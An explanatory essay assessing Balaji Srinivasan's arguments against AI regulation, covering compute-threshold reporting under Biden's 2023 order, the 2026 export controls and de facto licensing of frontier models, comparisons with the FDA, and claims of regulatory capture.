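# Balaji Srinivasan's opposition to AI regulation and state control of AI

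## The 2023 executive order and the argument from precedent

Balaji Srinivasan is an American technology investor and writer. He co-founded Counsyl, a company that sold genetic tests to couples planning to have children, and later Earn.com, a paid-email start-up. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase bought Earn.com and made him its chief technology officer. He has also taught statistics at Stanford and been a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In *The Network State* (2022), he argued that online communities could pool their money, buy land and eventually win recognition as countries.

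Srinivasan opposes government licensing and oversight of AI. He explained why in December 2023, in a two-hour interview with Nathan Labenz on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, titled *Balaji Srinivasan on Polytheistic AI, Human-AI Symbiosis, and Prospects for AI Control*. He argues that a small first rule will lead to large ones, which will add up to a "software FDA", an approval agency for programs modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration. He thinks such rules serve the people who lobby for them. He also believes that the US government, which would run the system, wants control and does not care about safety. Of these claims, events since 2023 have most directly tested the one about small rules, which he made about the executive order on AI that President Joe Biden had signed six weeks before the interview.

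The kind of rule that order contained matters a good deal. Licensing means that nobody may release a product or begin an activity until an authority approves it, as with new drugs in the United States. A reporting duty is much lighter, because the developer must tell the government certain facts but needs no approval. Either kind of rule can include a compute threshold, so that it applies only when training a model takes more than a set amount of computation. That amount is counted in operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication.

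### What Biden ordered

Biden signed the order on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start collecting information from companies developing or planning to develop "dual-use foundation models" (Federal Register, 2023). These are broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. Companies had to report their current and planned training runs, who held the finished model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces), and how they were protecting the weights from theft. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw dangerous behavior out of a model.

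Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the reporting requirement covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the model learned mainly from biological sequence data. Owners also had to report any computing cluster that could theoretically perform 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would reach the 10^26 threshold in a million seconds, or under twelve days.

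Biden based the order on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over private industry for national defense. This let him issue the order without a vote in Congress, but it also meant that a later president could revoke all of it the same way.

Srinivasan calls this a "compute ban", which is wrong. Section 4.2 imposed a reporting duty, not a ban or a license. A company could train a model with 10^27 or 10^28 operations so long as it filed its reports, and the section gave the Commerce Department no power to refuse. If the model did terribly in red-team tests, the company had to report those results.

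But the text supports his suspicion better than it supports his label. Biden also told the Secretary of Homeland Security to study which models might contribute to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, and to recommend ways of "regulating or overseeing the training, deployment, publication, or use of these models". The Secretary of Commerce had to do something similar for models with open weights, whose developers publish the parameters for anyone to run and alter. Nobody had decided to require a license, but officials had written instructions to consider what should follow the reports, so a critic who guessed that more was coming was reading the order correctly.

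### How a small rule is supposed to grow

Srinivasan's argument from precedent is scattered across the interview, but it goes roughly like this. A limit looks generous when it is written, and then the technology catches up with it. At first the rule affects only a few rich players, so nobody else objects. By the time it reaches everyone, the forms, the officials, and the habit of compliance are already in place, and extending the rule is far easier than creating it was. So the time to resist is at the start, when the rule looks too small to be worth a fight.

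Srinivasan likens the threshold of 10^26 operations in Biden's order to Bill Gates's supposed remark that 640 kilobytes of memory should be enough for anybody. He grants that Gates never said it, but he likes the line for the mindset it captures.

The arithmetic behind the joke is sound. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by the research institute Epoch AI, uses a growth rate of 4.6 times a year for the largest training runs. In its list of very large models, Epoch AI puts GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 operations. The threshold was five times that. If the largest run grows by a factor of g each year, it reaches the threshold in t = ln 5 / ln g years. That is about 14 months if g is 4, a little under 13 if g is 4.6, and exactly a year if g is 5. A rule that covered no existing model when Biden signed it would therefore start to cover the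 largest ones soon afterward, without being amended.

In practice it took somewhat longer. The first model that Epoch AI places above the 10^26 line is Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, almost two years after GPT-4. Grok-3 used an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 operations, about 22 times as many as GPT-4, which means compute grew nearly fivefold a year between the two. Epoch's list, which runs to about the middle of 2025, has just one other model above the line, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and Epoch marks that estimate as speculative. Its median projection is around 30 such models by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The 2027 projection will have to stand in for a count of models above the line today, which would be hard to make because many developers do not publish enough about their training for anyone to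 calculate the compute directly.

Biden's lawyers had anticipated the problem. The 10^26 figure was a placeholder, and the order required the Secretary of Commerce to replace it and then to update the conditions "as needed on a regular basis". The comparison with 640K is therefore a bit unfair. But the Secretary could lower the threshold as well as raise it, and would have had a reason to lower it. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* points out that better algorithms make a compute threshold less effective, because developers learn to get the same abilities out of less computation. An official who worried about what models can do would feel pressure to lower the number while growing budgets were already pushing more models over it.

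Srinivasan is right that in a field that grows fivefold a year, a fixed threshold covers more models over time without any change to the rule. If two hundred models exceed the threshold instead of two, developers file two hundred sets of paperwork. The reporting duty then reaches more developers, but this growth gives no reason to expect that the duty will turn into a license, so that step needs a separate argument.

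Srinivasan's example is the tax form. "Have you seen the first IRS tax form?" he asks Labenz, and says that such forms always start out simple. Only the "super, super, super rich" have to pay, everyone else decides the tax doesn't concern them, and it expands gradually. He openly defends this kind of reasoning. "Slippery slope isn't a fallacy," he says. "It's literally how things work." He says some people in business take a hard line on precedents because they understand this, and gives Apple and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, as examples.

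Srinivasan is right that a slippery slope argument need not be a fallacy. If the first rule makes the second easier to adopt, for example by creating an office with a record of every developer's name and the size of every cluster, then fear of the second is a decent reason to oppose the first. But if the second rule would have been just as likely anyway, opposing the first does nothing to prevent it. Historical cases therefore support the argument to the extent that they show an early rule making later ones easier to adopt, and the fact that a rule expanded is only weak evidence of this.

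### Rules that grew and rules that shrank

The income tax is a good example for Srinivasan, up to a point. Under the 1913 law, the great majority of Americans owed nothing. The basic rate was 1 percent, and surcharges raised the top rate to 7 percent on income above $500,000. By 1918, with the country at war, the top rate was 77 percent. During the Second World War it reached 94 percent, and Congress also extended the tax to ordinary wage earners. The number of Americans who owed it rose from about 4 million in 1939 to more than 40 million in 1945. The top rate has since fallen to 37 percent, but the tax has never gone back to applying only to the rich.

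But Congress had taxed incomes before the 1913 form. It did so during the Civil War and let that tax lapse in 1872. It tried again in 1894, and the Supreme Court struck the law down a year later. Someone judging from precedent in 1880 would have concluded that income taxes are temporary. Wars also account for most of both great expansions of the tax. A defender of Srinivasan can reply that emergencies always come eventually, and that when war came, the tax machinery of 1913 was ready. That seems right, and it is a better argument than the boiling frog. It makes the danger of a small rule depend on whether a government will use it in a crisis.

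By contrast, the US government eventually relaxed its controls on encryption. In the early 1990s it treated strong encryption software as a munition, and companies needed a license to export it. In practice, exporters could get easy approval for mass-market products only if the keys were no longer than 40 bits. This was another fixed number in a fast-moving field, and cheap computing made 40-bit keys easy to break. In 1997 a graduate student broke one in a few hours with a network of ordinary workstations. Software companies opposed the rule because foreign rivals could sell stronger products, and civil libertarians fought it in court as a restriction on speech. In 1996 President Bill Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's export rules. In January 2000 the department began letting companies sell most retail products abroad with keys of any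 length, after a one-time review.

This was an actual licensing regime, far stricter than anything in section 4.2, and its scope shrank. Its threshold became obsolete, which helped to discredit the rule, whereas on Srinivasan's account it should have made the rule more restrictive. The Commerce Department still kept its power over exports of sensitive technology, and that power became important a quarter of a century later.

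Biden's own order was the shortest-lived of all, lasting less than fifteen months, although it had been expected to cover the whole industry. President Donald Trump rescinded it on January 20, 2025, the day he took office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). Within days he signed another order telling officials to review every policy and regulation that agencies had adopted under Biden's (Federal Register, 2025). xAI released Grok-3 a few weeks later, so on Epoch's estimates no model released while the general threshold was in force crossed it. The duty to report planned training would still have applied to a run like Grok-3's while xAI was preparing it.

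One piece did survive, the AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up within its National Institute of Standards and Technology in the days after Biden's order. The Trump administration kept the institute and in June 2025 renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. This slightly supports the view that offices outlast the orders that produced them.

Three cases are too few to settle the argument. People remember the income tax because it survived and grew, but hardly anyone remembers the rules that lapsed, so a list of famous precedents will always overstate how often rules expand. The cases do suggest that a rule's legal form matters, as does who wants it removed. The modern income tax had a constitutional amendment behind it and helped pay for two world wars, while Biden's order took effect on his signature alone.

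### Licensing without a law

If the story had ended in January 2025, the precedent argument would look poor. Then came 2026.

In April 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Trump responded on June 2 by signing an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directed several agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models counted, based on classified tests of their cyber abilities, so this order, unlike the 2023 one, had no published numerical threshold. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes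 a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

The legal journal Just Security argued that the disclaimer conceded very little, because a president cannot create a mandatory license by order alone. A license would require a new law from Congress or authority under an existing statute, and the June order invoked no such statute.

On June 12, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and on Fable, the related model that Anthropic had opened to the public. According to *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, the controls required a license for use by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic responded by switching Fable off for everyone. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*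 reports that the trigger was apparently a warning from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, and criticizes the government for acting without a formal test or agreed standard. The government dropped the controls about two and a half weeks later, a reversal covered in Fortune's *Anthropic’s Fable is back. But U.S. AI policy is still a mess* (2026). Anthropic restored the models on July 1.

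On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said openly that the government had requested this. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the company said it did not think such a process "should become the long-term default". OpenAI could not release the model widely until the administration gave what the news site Axios called a green light, on July 8.

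Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the result de facto licensing, meaning control over model releases that works like licensing but has no basis in a licensing law. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he concedes that no single step amounts to a licensing regime but argues that together they do. People on the other side of politics agree. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the order had really set up an involuntary preapproval regime, and that the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 had proved it.

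"Licensing" is an imprecise label here. Fable was already on sale when the controls took effect, so that case was closer to a recall than to a refused license, and no rule stopped OpenAI from launching GPT-5.6 on the day it had planned. The request worked because of what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. A company that asks permission because it has just watched a competitor lose its best product is in much the same position as one that needs a license, except that it has no published criteria to meet and no obvious way to appeal. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not release the text. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers.

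In December 2023, Srinivasan said that Washington was working its way toward controlling which AI systems people could use. In June 2026, officials were deciding when the public could have GPT-5.6, which few people who dismissed the slippery slope argument in 2023 would have predicted. Their administration had taken office promising to get out of the industry's way. That makes his forecast look better, since it suggests that the pull toward control does not depend on which party holds power.

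Srinivasan's forecast did well, but his argument was much weaker because it lacks a causal link between Biden's order and the 2026 controls on Anthropic. Trump had scrapped the order seventeen months before those controls. The Commerce Department used export powers decades older than the order to address concerns about hacking raised by one model's abilities in the spring of 2026. It did not act on reports filed under section 4.2 or on any compute threshold. The Congressional Research Service does note that some tasks in the June order resemble tasks in Biden's, and the standards agency that hosts the renamed institute has a consulting role in the new framework, so there was some continuity. But if Biden had never signed his order, Mythos would still have alarmed the government and the export laws would still have been there, so it is hard to see why June 2026 would have gone differently.

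This is awkward for Srinivasan's advice, which was to resist the first rule. In effect the country followed it, since the first rule was short-lived and Congress passed no licensing law in its place. De facto licensing arrived anyway, in a rougher form. Transformer calls it the worst version of a licensing regime, and Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes an administration that shapes the industry case by case without spelling out the rules. Conner draws the opposite lesson from Srinivasan and wants Congress to pass a law giving the president a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and a possible override by Congress. On this view, a clear statute limits officials' discretion, and without one they are more likely to act as they see fit.

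Two searches found no comment by Srinivasan on the 2026 measures, but that is too little searching to show that he has made none. His interview with Labenz suggests how he would probably reply. He says that AI developers forget that the law is the platform underneath their computers, and that anyone serious about technology needs their own sovereignty. Someone who believes that would not be reassured by a better statute, and would take the export controls as proof that a government with enough general powers does not need a first rule at all. That may well be true, but it is a different argument from the one about precedent, because under it, whether anyone fought the 2023 reporting duty no longer matters.

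## The comparison with the Food and Drug Administration

Srinivasan expects officials to misuse any power to approve AI, because he thinks the FDA has misused its power over drugs. He told Labenz that a "software FDA" would aim to "decelerate, control, regulate, red tape the entire space", and that fear of Terminators would turn into a million rules on whether people can set up servers.

The real FDA took decades to get that power. The first national drug law, in 1906, let officials act against mislabeled or adulterated medicines already on sale. In 1938, after a liquid antibacterial drug had poisoned more than 100 people, Congress required manufacturers to submit evidence of safety, but they could start selling after 60 days unless the agency objected. In 1962, after thalidomide had maimed thousands of babies abroad, Congress began requiring them to prove that a drug works and to wait for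 permission before selling it. This history fits the precedent argument about as well as the income tax does, although Congress was reacting to a disaster in both 1938 and 1962.

### Counsyl, Twitter and the FDA job

Srinivasan came to the subject through Counsyl, which he founded with his brother Ramji. At the time, doctors relied partly on a couple's ethnicity to decide which inherited diseases to test them for, which missed some carriers. In *Balaji Srinivasan*, an interview with the libertarian magazine Reason, he said that Counsyl offered one test for every major single-gene disease and that it cost less than the older tests.

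On Twitter, Srinivasan attacked the FDA for approving drugs too slowly. "For every thalidomide though, many dead from slow approvals," he wrote, as Keown quoted in *Silicon Valley Exec Meets Trump for FDA Job* (2017). He also suggested disbanding the agency and letting an online ratings tool like Yelp show which drugs work best.

On January 12, 2017, Srinivasan met President-elect Trump, reportedly about a job at the FDA. Within days Keown was calling him a possible front-runner to lead it, and he had deleted all but one of his tweets. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander was delighted, and in Slate Star Codex's *Watch New Health Picks* he promised to count it against his own views if Srinivasan got the job and carried out his policies but the drug industry failed to improve dramatically. The biotech press was more nervous. Endpoints News' *Libertarian ideas on FDA deregulation threaten biotech*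 warned of a deregulation "born out of a disgust for the bureaucracy". In March Trump instead chose Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA official, as Brennan reported in *Trump Taps Scott Gottlieb to Head FDA* (2017).

Srinivasan's proposals vary so much that it is hard to say what he would have done in the job. In the Reason interview he praised Gottlieb and said he would keep "most, or really all, of the existing FDA intact", while adding special zones where a willing doctor could treat a willing patient. *The One Commandment*, a chapter of *The Network State*, goes much further and describes a hypothetical society with "the absolute right for anyone to buy or sell any medical product". Both proposals would let people leave the FDA's system, which he prefers to fixing it. The Foresight Institute's *The Pseudonymous Economy & Transhumanism* reports his view that starting another country would be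 easier than reforming the FDA.

### Deaths from delay

Srinivasan argues that officials at the agency who want to avoid blame will delay drugs longer than is good for patients. They get in trouble if they approve a drug that kills people, because the victims can be named. But if they spend six extra years on a drug that works, the people who die waiting never learn that it would have saved them. On The Network State Podcast's *The Don't Die Network State with Bryan Johnson* (2026), Srinivasan described an idea for making these deaths visible, which was to buy Google ads to find people who had lost a relative during such a delay and tell them that the drug came later.

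He says on the podcast that every extra death in those six years is directly attributable to the FDA, because the drug was the same at the end as at the start. This overlooks that when a company applies, nobody knows for certain whether its drug is safe and effective, and the review is meant to find out. Anyone who counts the deaths from delay also has to count the harm that delay prevents, as it did with thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, an FDA examiner, kept asking the manufacturer for more data, and while she held up the application, doctors abroad discovered that the drug was causing birth defects.

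A simple rule does both. Let p be the chance that a new product is harmful, H the lives it costs if it gets out, and q the share of harmful products that a review catches. Let B be the lives that a good product saves each year and D the delay in years. Review is worth having when

q · p · H > (1 − p) · B · D

The left side is the average number of lives that review saves per product, and the right side is the average number lost while people wait for good products.

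In an invented example, p = 0.05, q = 0.8, B = 2,000 lives a year and D = 2 years. The delay causes 0.95 × 2,000 × 2 = 3,800 expected deaths. If a harmful product would kill 100,000 people, review prevents 0.8 × 0.05 × 100,000 = 4,000 expected deaths, slightly more than the delay causes, and another two months of delay would reverse the result. If a harmful product would kill 10,000, review prevents only 400 and does far more harm than good.

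The two-year review is a terrible idea largely because it takes so long. In the same example, a 30-day review would lead to about 156 deaths from delay, and at H = 10,000 it would prevent as many deaths as it caused if it caught just under a third of the harmful products. Calling every form of review an "FDA" assumes, without argument, that AI review must have the FDA's delays.

The rule omits some harms and benefits of review. Review permanently blocks some good products and discourages companies from developing others, but it also makes companies produce evidence that is useful well beyond the approval decision.

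H also depends on how long a product stays in use. If a product kills h people a year and is withdrawn after T years, then H = h · T. If h is 50,000, the product kills 100,000 people in two years, but only about 10,000 if its maker withdraws it after ten weeks. So a person who expects quick detection and easy withdrawal can reasonably reject a review that someone else with the same values thinks essential.

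The dispute over AI is largely about how much harm it could do and whether people could stop it. Srinivasan thinks the harm is limited and that people can stop it. He told Labenz that "the off switch exists", that Apple or Google can push an update to a billion devices, and that to survive without people, an AI would need huge numbers of robots to mine ore and build data centers. His model for a good decision is ending the rule that kept commercial traffic off the early internet. He told Ferriss in *Balaji Srinivasan on The Future of Bitcoin and Ethereum* that opponents correctly predicted spam, porn and malware, but "the benefit was worth it".

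That seems correct about the internet. Spam is annoying, but engineers can write a filter the following week. A company can switch off a model, however, only while it controls every copy. Once a developer has published the weights, nobody can recall them, so T has no upper limit. Srinivasan conjectures in response that anyone with the weights can find inputs that break the system. Even if he is right, that would not help much against a person who runs a private copy and never types those inputs.

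### What happened with drugs

Economists have tried to measure whether drug regulators are too slow. The classic study is Sam Peltzman's 1973 analysis of the 1962 law. Companies introduced about 40 new chemical entities a year from 1951 to 1962, and about 16 a year afterward. Peltzman used the earlier relationship between the size of the prescription market and the number of new drugs to predict what companies would have introduced without the law, and on that basis attributed the fall to the law. He also found little sign that the new drugs were any better, and estimated that the net loss to consumers was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on prescriptions.

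This evidence supports Srinivasan, but it probably overstates the damage. When Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain in 1978, they found that research productivity had dropped about sixfold in America during the 1960s, but also about threefold in Britain, which had no such law, so something besides the FDA contributed to the decline. The older drugs were also worse than Peltzman's results suggest. The FDA reviewed medicines it had allowed onto the market before 1962, and by 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective.

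It is better to ask how strict the agency should be for each disease, as Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat did in a more recent paper (2019). Under the usual standard, a useless drug has a 2.5 percent chance of passing its trial by luck. They used data on the damage each disease does to find the standard that would do patients the least total harm, counting both the harm of approving a bad drug and the harm of rejecting a good one. For pancreatic cancer, which kills quickly and had no good treatment, the best figure was between 23.9 and 27.8 percent, so the usual standard was about ten times too strict. For prostate cancer it was 1.2 to 1.5 percent, so the usual standard was too lax.

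Srinivasan is therefore right about some diseases and wrong about others. His favorite example is insulin, which he says went from first experiments to mass production in two years. Diabetes was killing patients, and anyone could see the drug's effect. The results also count against a single standard for all of AI, since a tool that summarizes meetings and a model that can find flaws in banking software have very different values of H. But Isakov and colleagues could look up how many people each disease kills, and nobody has a similar table for AI.

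### What a trial of an AI model would test

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, wrote *Reputation and Power*, a long history of the FDA that Srinivasan has cited. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Carson Ezell define approval regulation as a required minimum of experiments plus a government license that depends on the results. They conclude that such regulation, "simplistically applied", would fit the risks of the most advanced models poorly.

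FDA-style approval is hard to apply to AI partly because it is hard to design the trial. A drug trial has a disease, an outcome such as survival, and a comparison group. A general-purpose model has no single job, so it is unclear what "works" would mean, and the AI Now Institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?* (2024) found no consensus among its experts on what counts as efficacy for AI. Safety is also hard to test because people attack AI models on purpose, whereas a drug's chemistry doesn't depend on what the patient wants. If a few hundred testers fail to get dangerous help out of a model, that proves little about what a million users will manage. Carpenter and Ezell also point to uncertainty so deep that nobody can put a probability on the harm, which means p and H in the rule above are guesses.

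An essay in Fortune (2026) goes further and rejects the idea that tests before release can establish the risk at all. It argues that everyone is capable of crime, yet we punish people only for crimes they commit. This is a decent argument for liability, but it is weaker when the harm is so large that no company could pay for it afterward.

The product is also hard to define. The FDA approves a particular compound at a particular dose for a particular use. AI developers revise their models constantly, other companies build on them, and outsiders retrain the open ones. If every revision needs a new approval, D applies again each time. If not, the model on sale soon differs from the one that was approved. A drug in a warehouse also harms nobody, whereas a company can use a model internally long before it asks for permission to release it. AI Now calls an "FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor and would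 prefer to apply specific FDA-style rules at specific points in the supply chain.

Srinivasan barely discusses trust, one of the benefits of approval. Buyers who cannot tell good medicines from bad ones may avoid both. Carpenter, Justin Grimmer and Eric Lomazoff argued in 2010 that an approval rule can therefore enlarge a market by giving people reason to trust the products on sale. The effect would probably be smaller for chatbots, which the public adopted without official approval, than for AI that reads hospital scans. The same effect would help explain why a biotech trade paper was frightened of Srinivasan, even though he wanted to free biotech from the FDA.

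The biggest difference between drugs and AI is consent, and it weakens Srinivasan's case. "Your body, your choice" is a strong argument when the person taking the drug bears the risk. He compares patients who try new drugs to test pilots, but test pilots do not usually harm people who never agreed to the risk. The AI harms that worry governments most, such as cyberattacks and engineered diseases, fall almost entirely on third parties. His idea of special zones fails for the same reason. An unapproved drug taken in Malta mostly affects the patient, but model weights published there are available worldwide within hours. Even if Srinivasan is right about drugs, much of his argument does not apply to AI.

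### Reactors and airports

The first of Srinivasan's two other comparisons is with nuclear technology. He says fear-driven rules in the early 1970s gave us the "worst of all worlds where you can blow people up" but cannot build power plants. He exaggerates, since reactors still supply nearly a fifth of American electricity. But they could have supplied much more, and coal smoke kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does, even counting Chernobyl. Nobody blames regulators for deaths of that kind. He also complains that we have no nuclear submarines, but all of the US Navy's submarines run on reactors. America's merchant ships do not, and this contrast supports his point that the military kept the technology and the public lost it.

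It is less clear how much of this was due to regulation. Utilities also canceled reactors because interest rates were high and demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected. Safety rules for power plants also did not produce the bombs, which came first. Hardly anyone would want a free market in enriched uranium, and presumably Srinivasan wouldn't either. Nuclear power is a good example of a government overestimating H, but H is enormous for nuclear weapons, and the controls on them are worth the burden they impose.

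The other comparison is with the Transportation Security Administration, which screens airline passengers. Congress created it after the hijackings of September 11, 2001, though Srinivasan says it grew out of the threat of nuclear terrorism. He thinks the agency cares about how safety looks, and there is some evidence for this. In 2015, undercover investigators reportedly got fake weapons and explosives past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, which would put q at about 4 percent. The true benefit is larger than that suggests, because such tests miss anyone whom the checks deter from trying. Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon estimated in 2007 that new baggage checks had pushed enough travelers onto the roads to cause 129 extra deaths in three months. It is easy to imagine an AI agency that demands a lot of paperwork and catches almost nothing, which would be the worst outcome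 on anybody's values.

### Ratings instead of officials

Srinivasan would rather rely on ratings and reputation. In a 2021 conversation with Sam Harris, summarized in Summify's *The Reckoning to Come*, he described companies such as Uber and Amazon as "cloud regulators" that watch quality through constant reviews, and conceded that people can game the reviews. On his own podcast, he complained that the FDA does not pool patients' reports from around the world, even though a drug affects similar bodies in much the same way everywhere. He contrasted this with Uber, where a passenger's rating follows them from New York to London.

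In terms of the rule, ratings can shorten T. If users report trouble within days, a bad product does less harm before it disappears, and there is less reason to delay good ones. This works very well for ordinary faults. For example, you can learn more about a driver from a thousand passengers than from a licensing exam.

Ratings work badly for rare disasters. If something goes catastrophically wrong once in a million uses, it takes about three million uses to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it happen, and until then the ratings look perfect. Ratings also miss harm that users cannot recognize. Vioxx, a painkiller that the FDA approved in 1999, raised the risk of heart attacks, but heart attacks are common and no patient could know that the pill had caused theirs. The manufacturer withdrew it in 2004, after a trial with a placebo group showed the higher risk. The case reflects badly on the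 FDA, but it is a stronger argument against relying on ratings like Yelp's. Srinivasan partly concedes this on the podcast, where he says controlled studies are for small effects and big ones "jump out at you".

The most serious problem with relying on user ratings for AI is that people who misuse a model also rate it. A person who asks for help with a cyberattack and gets it will rate the model highly.

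### The argument in 2026

By 2026 people in Trump's own circle disagreed about FDA-style review of AI. Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to Trump, spoke in favor of it, and Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* replied that adopting it would be "a shocking policy reversal". In July the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said that there would be no FDA for AI. That same month OpenAI got the go-ahead to release GPT-5.6 widely, so the administration was already doing some of the work of such an agency.

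In October Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for research behind modern AI, called for an approval process like the FDA's. He has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. With eight billion lives at stake and the other invented numbers unchanged, review is worth its delay under the rule if the chance of catastrophe is above roughly one in 1.6 million, which is far below Hinton's estimate. This result is a little suspicious, because a large enough H will justify almost any regulation. But calling the risk absurd does not make it small, and Srinivasan's claim about the off switch would have to be very nearly certain to bring the risk down far enough. His better reply is about q, because if the agency has no test that can tell a catastrophic model from a safe one, it catches nothing, and the left side of the rule is zero however large H is.

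## Regulatory capture and who gains from AI rules

Srinivasan thinks much of the demand for AI rules comes from people who stand to gain from them. For example, companies that already know how to pass an approval test can benefit greatly from it, even if the test catches no problems. Economists call this problem regulatory capture, and George Stigler wrote the classic paper on it in 1971.

The Third Bit's *Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives a blatant example, the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling in the United States. After the Deepwater Horizon platform exploded in 2010 and killed eleven workers, investigators found that the agency had accepted meals, gifts and some illegal payments from the companies it regulated. Capture can also happen without bribes. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that lawmakers who don't understand a technology ask the people who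 do, and in AI those people tend to work for the dominant companies.

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, define capture as policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. A bad rule that officials devised without industry influence is therefore not capture, and neither is a good rule that a company lobbied for. For example, it is not capture if a laboratory shows an official sound evidence that models need a certain test, and the test is worth its cost. The definition is sensible but hard to apply, because proving capture means first showing what the public interest requires, which is usually the point in dispute.

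In his interview with Labenz, Srinivasan made three claims about who gains from AI regulation, without clearly separating them. He said AI laboratories lobby for regulation, but left mostly implicit the usual explanation that they want to keep rivals out. He also said licensed professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their political power to protect incomes that AI threatens, and that officials gain control with the help of sincere safety advocates, whom he called "useful idiots".

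### What the laboratories asked for

The case against the laboratories starts with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who told a Senate subcommittee on May 16, 2023, that government intervention "will be critical" (O'Brien, 2023, *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems*). According to Pirate Wires (2023), he wanted licenses for the most capable models, which would cover companies like Google and OpenAI but spare smaller open-source ones. When Senator Lindsey Graham suggested an agency "that issues licenses and takes them away", Altman agreed.

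Econlib criticized the testimony, arguing that OpenAI could protect its profits by having the government limit the number of competitors, and that this is easier than constantly improving ChatGPT. The venture capitalist Bill Gurley used the testimony in a talk on regulatory capture, where he also described how lobbyists for Verizon and Comcast got the Pennsylvania legislature to protect the companies from a start-up whose technology promised free city wifi (Fortune (2023)).

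OpenAI's other actions fit this story poorly. The company was already lobbying the European Union for a softer AI Act when Altman testified. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on the developers of the largest models. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". If he wanted licensing as a barrier to entry, he gave up on it within two years. OpenAI looks more like an ordinary company that prefers light rules to heavy ones.

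Wei and colleagues found that experts worried mostly about this ordinary kind of lobbying. In early 2024 they held 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and foundations, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Most feared that industry would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using rules against competitors, and two of those doubted it. One said developers had not yet managed to commercialize their products, and another said barriers to entry hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars.

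The sample is small, and the remark about products is out of date. By August 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) describes the best models as basically commodities, with Chinese and open-source competitors a few months behind and giving theirs away. A company with a very lucrative product that others can nearly match has a strong reason to want rules that keep them out, so the motive is stronger now than when the experts spoke.

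### Fixed costs and thresholds

Whether a rule keeps small companies out depends on how the cost of compliance varies with company size. A fixed cost takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If compliance costs every company $2 million a year, a start-up with $10 million in revenue spends 20 percent of its revenue on it, while Anthropic spends about 0.003 percent.

A revenue threshold limits this burden. If only companies with revenue above T have to comply, none pays more than F/T of its revenue, or 0.4 percent when T is $500 million. California chose that threshold for the heaviest duties in SB 53, its 2025 law on advanced AI, which Anthropic supported. A compute threshold has a similar effect at first, but it will gradually bring in smaller companies as computing gets cheaper.

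This defense is incomplete because many start-ups build on open models that larger companies trained. If a rule stops the larger company from publishing the weights, exempting the start-up does not help it.

### The accusations of 2026

On June 10, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay saying the government should have the legal power to block dangerous AI deployments. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance, and they did. The right-leaning Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* said Amodei's fears "conveniently crush his competition", while the left-leaning New Republic mocked his plan to stop "the products that are making him rich" from wiping everyone out.

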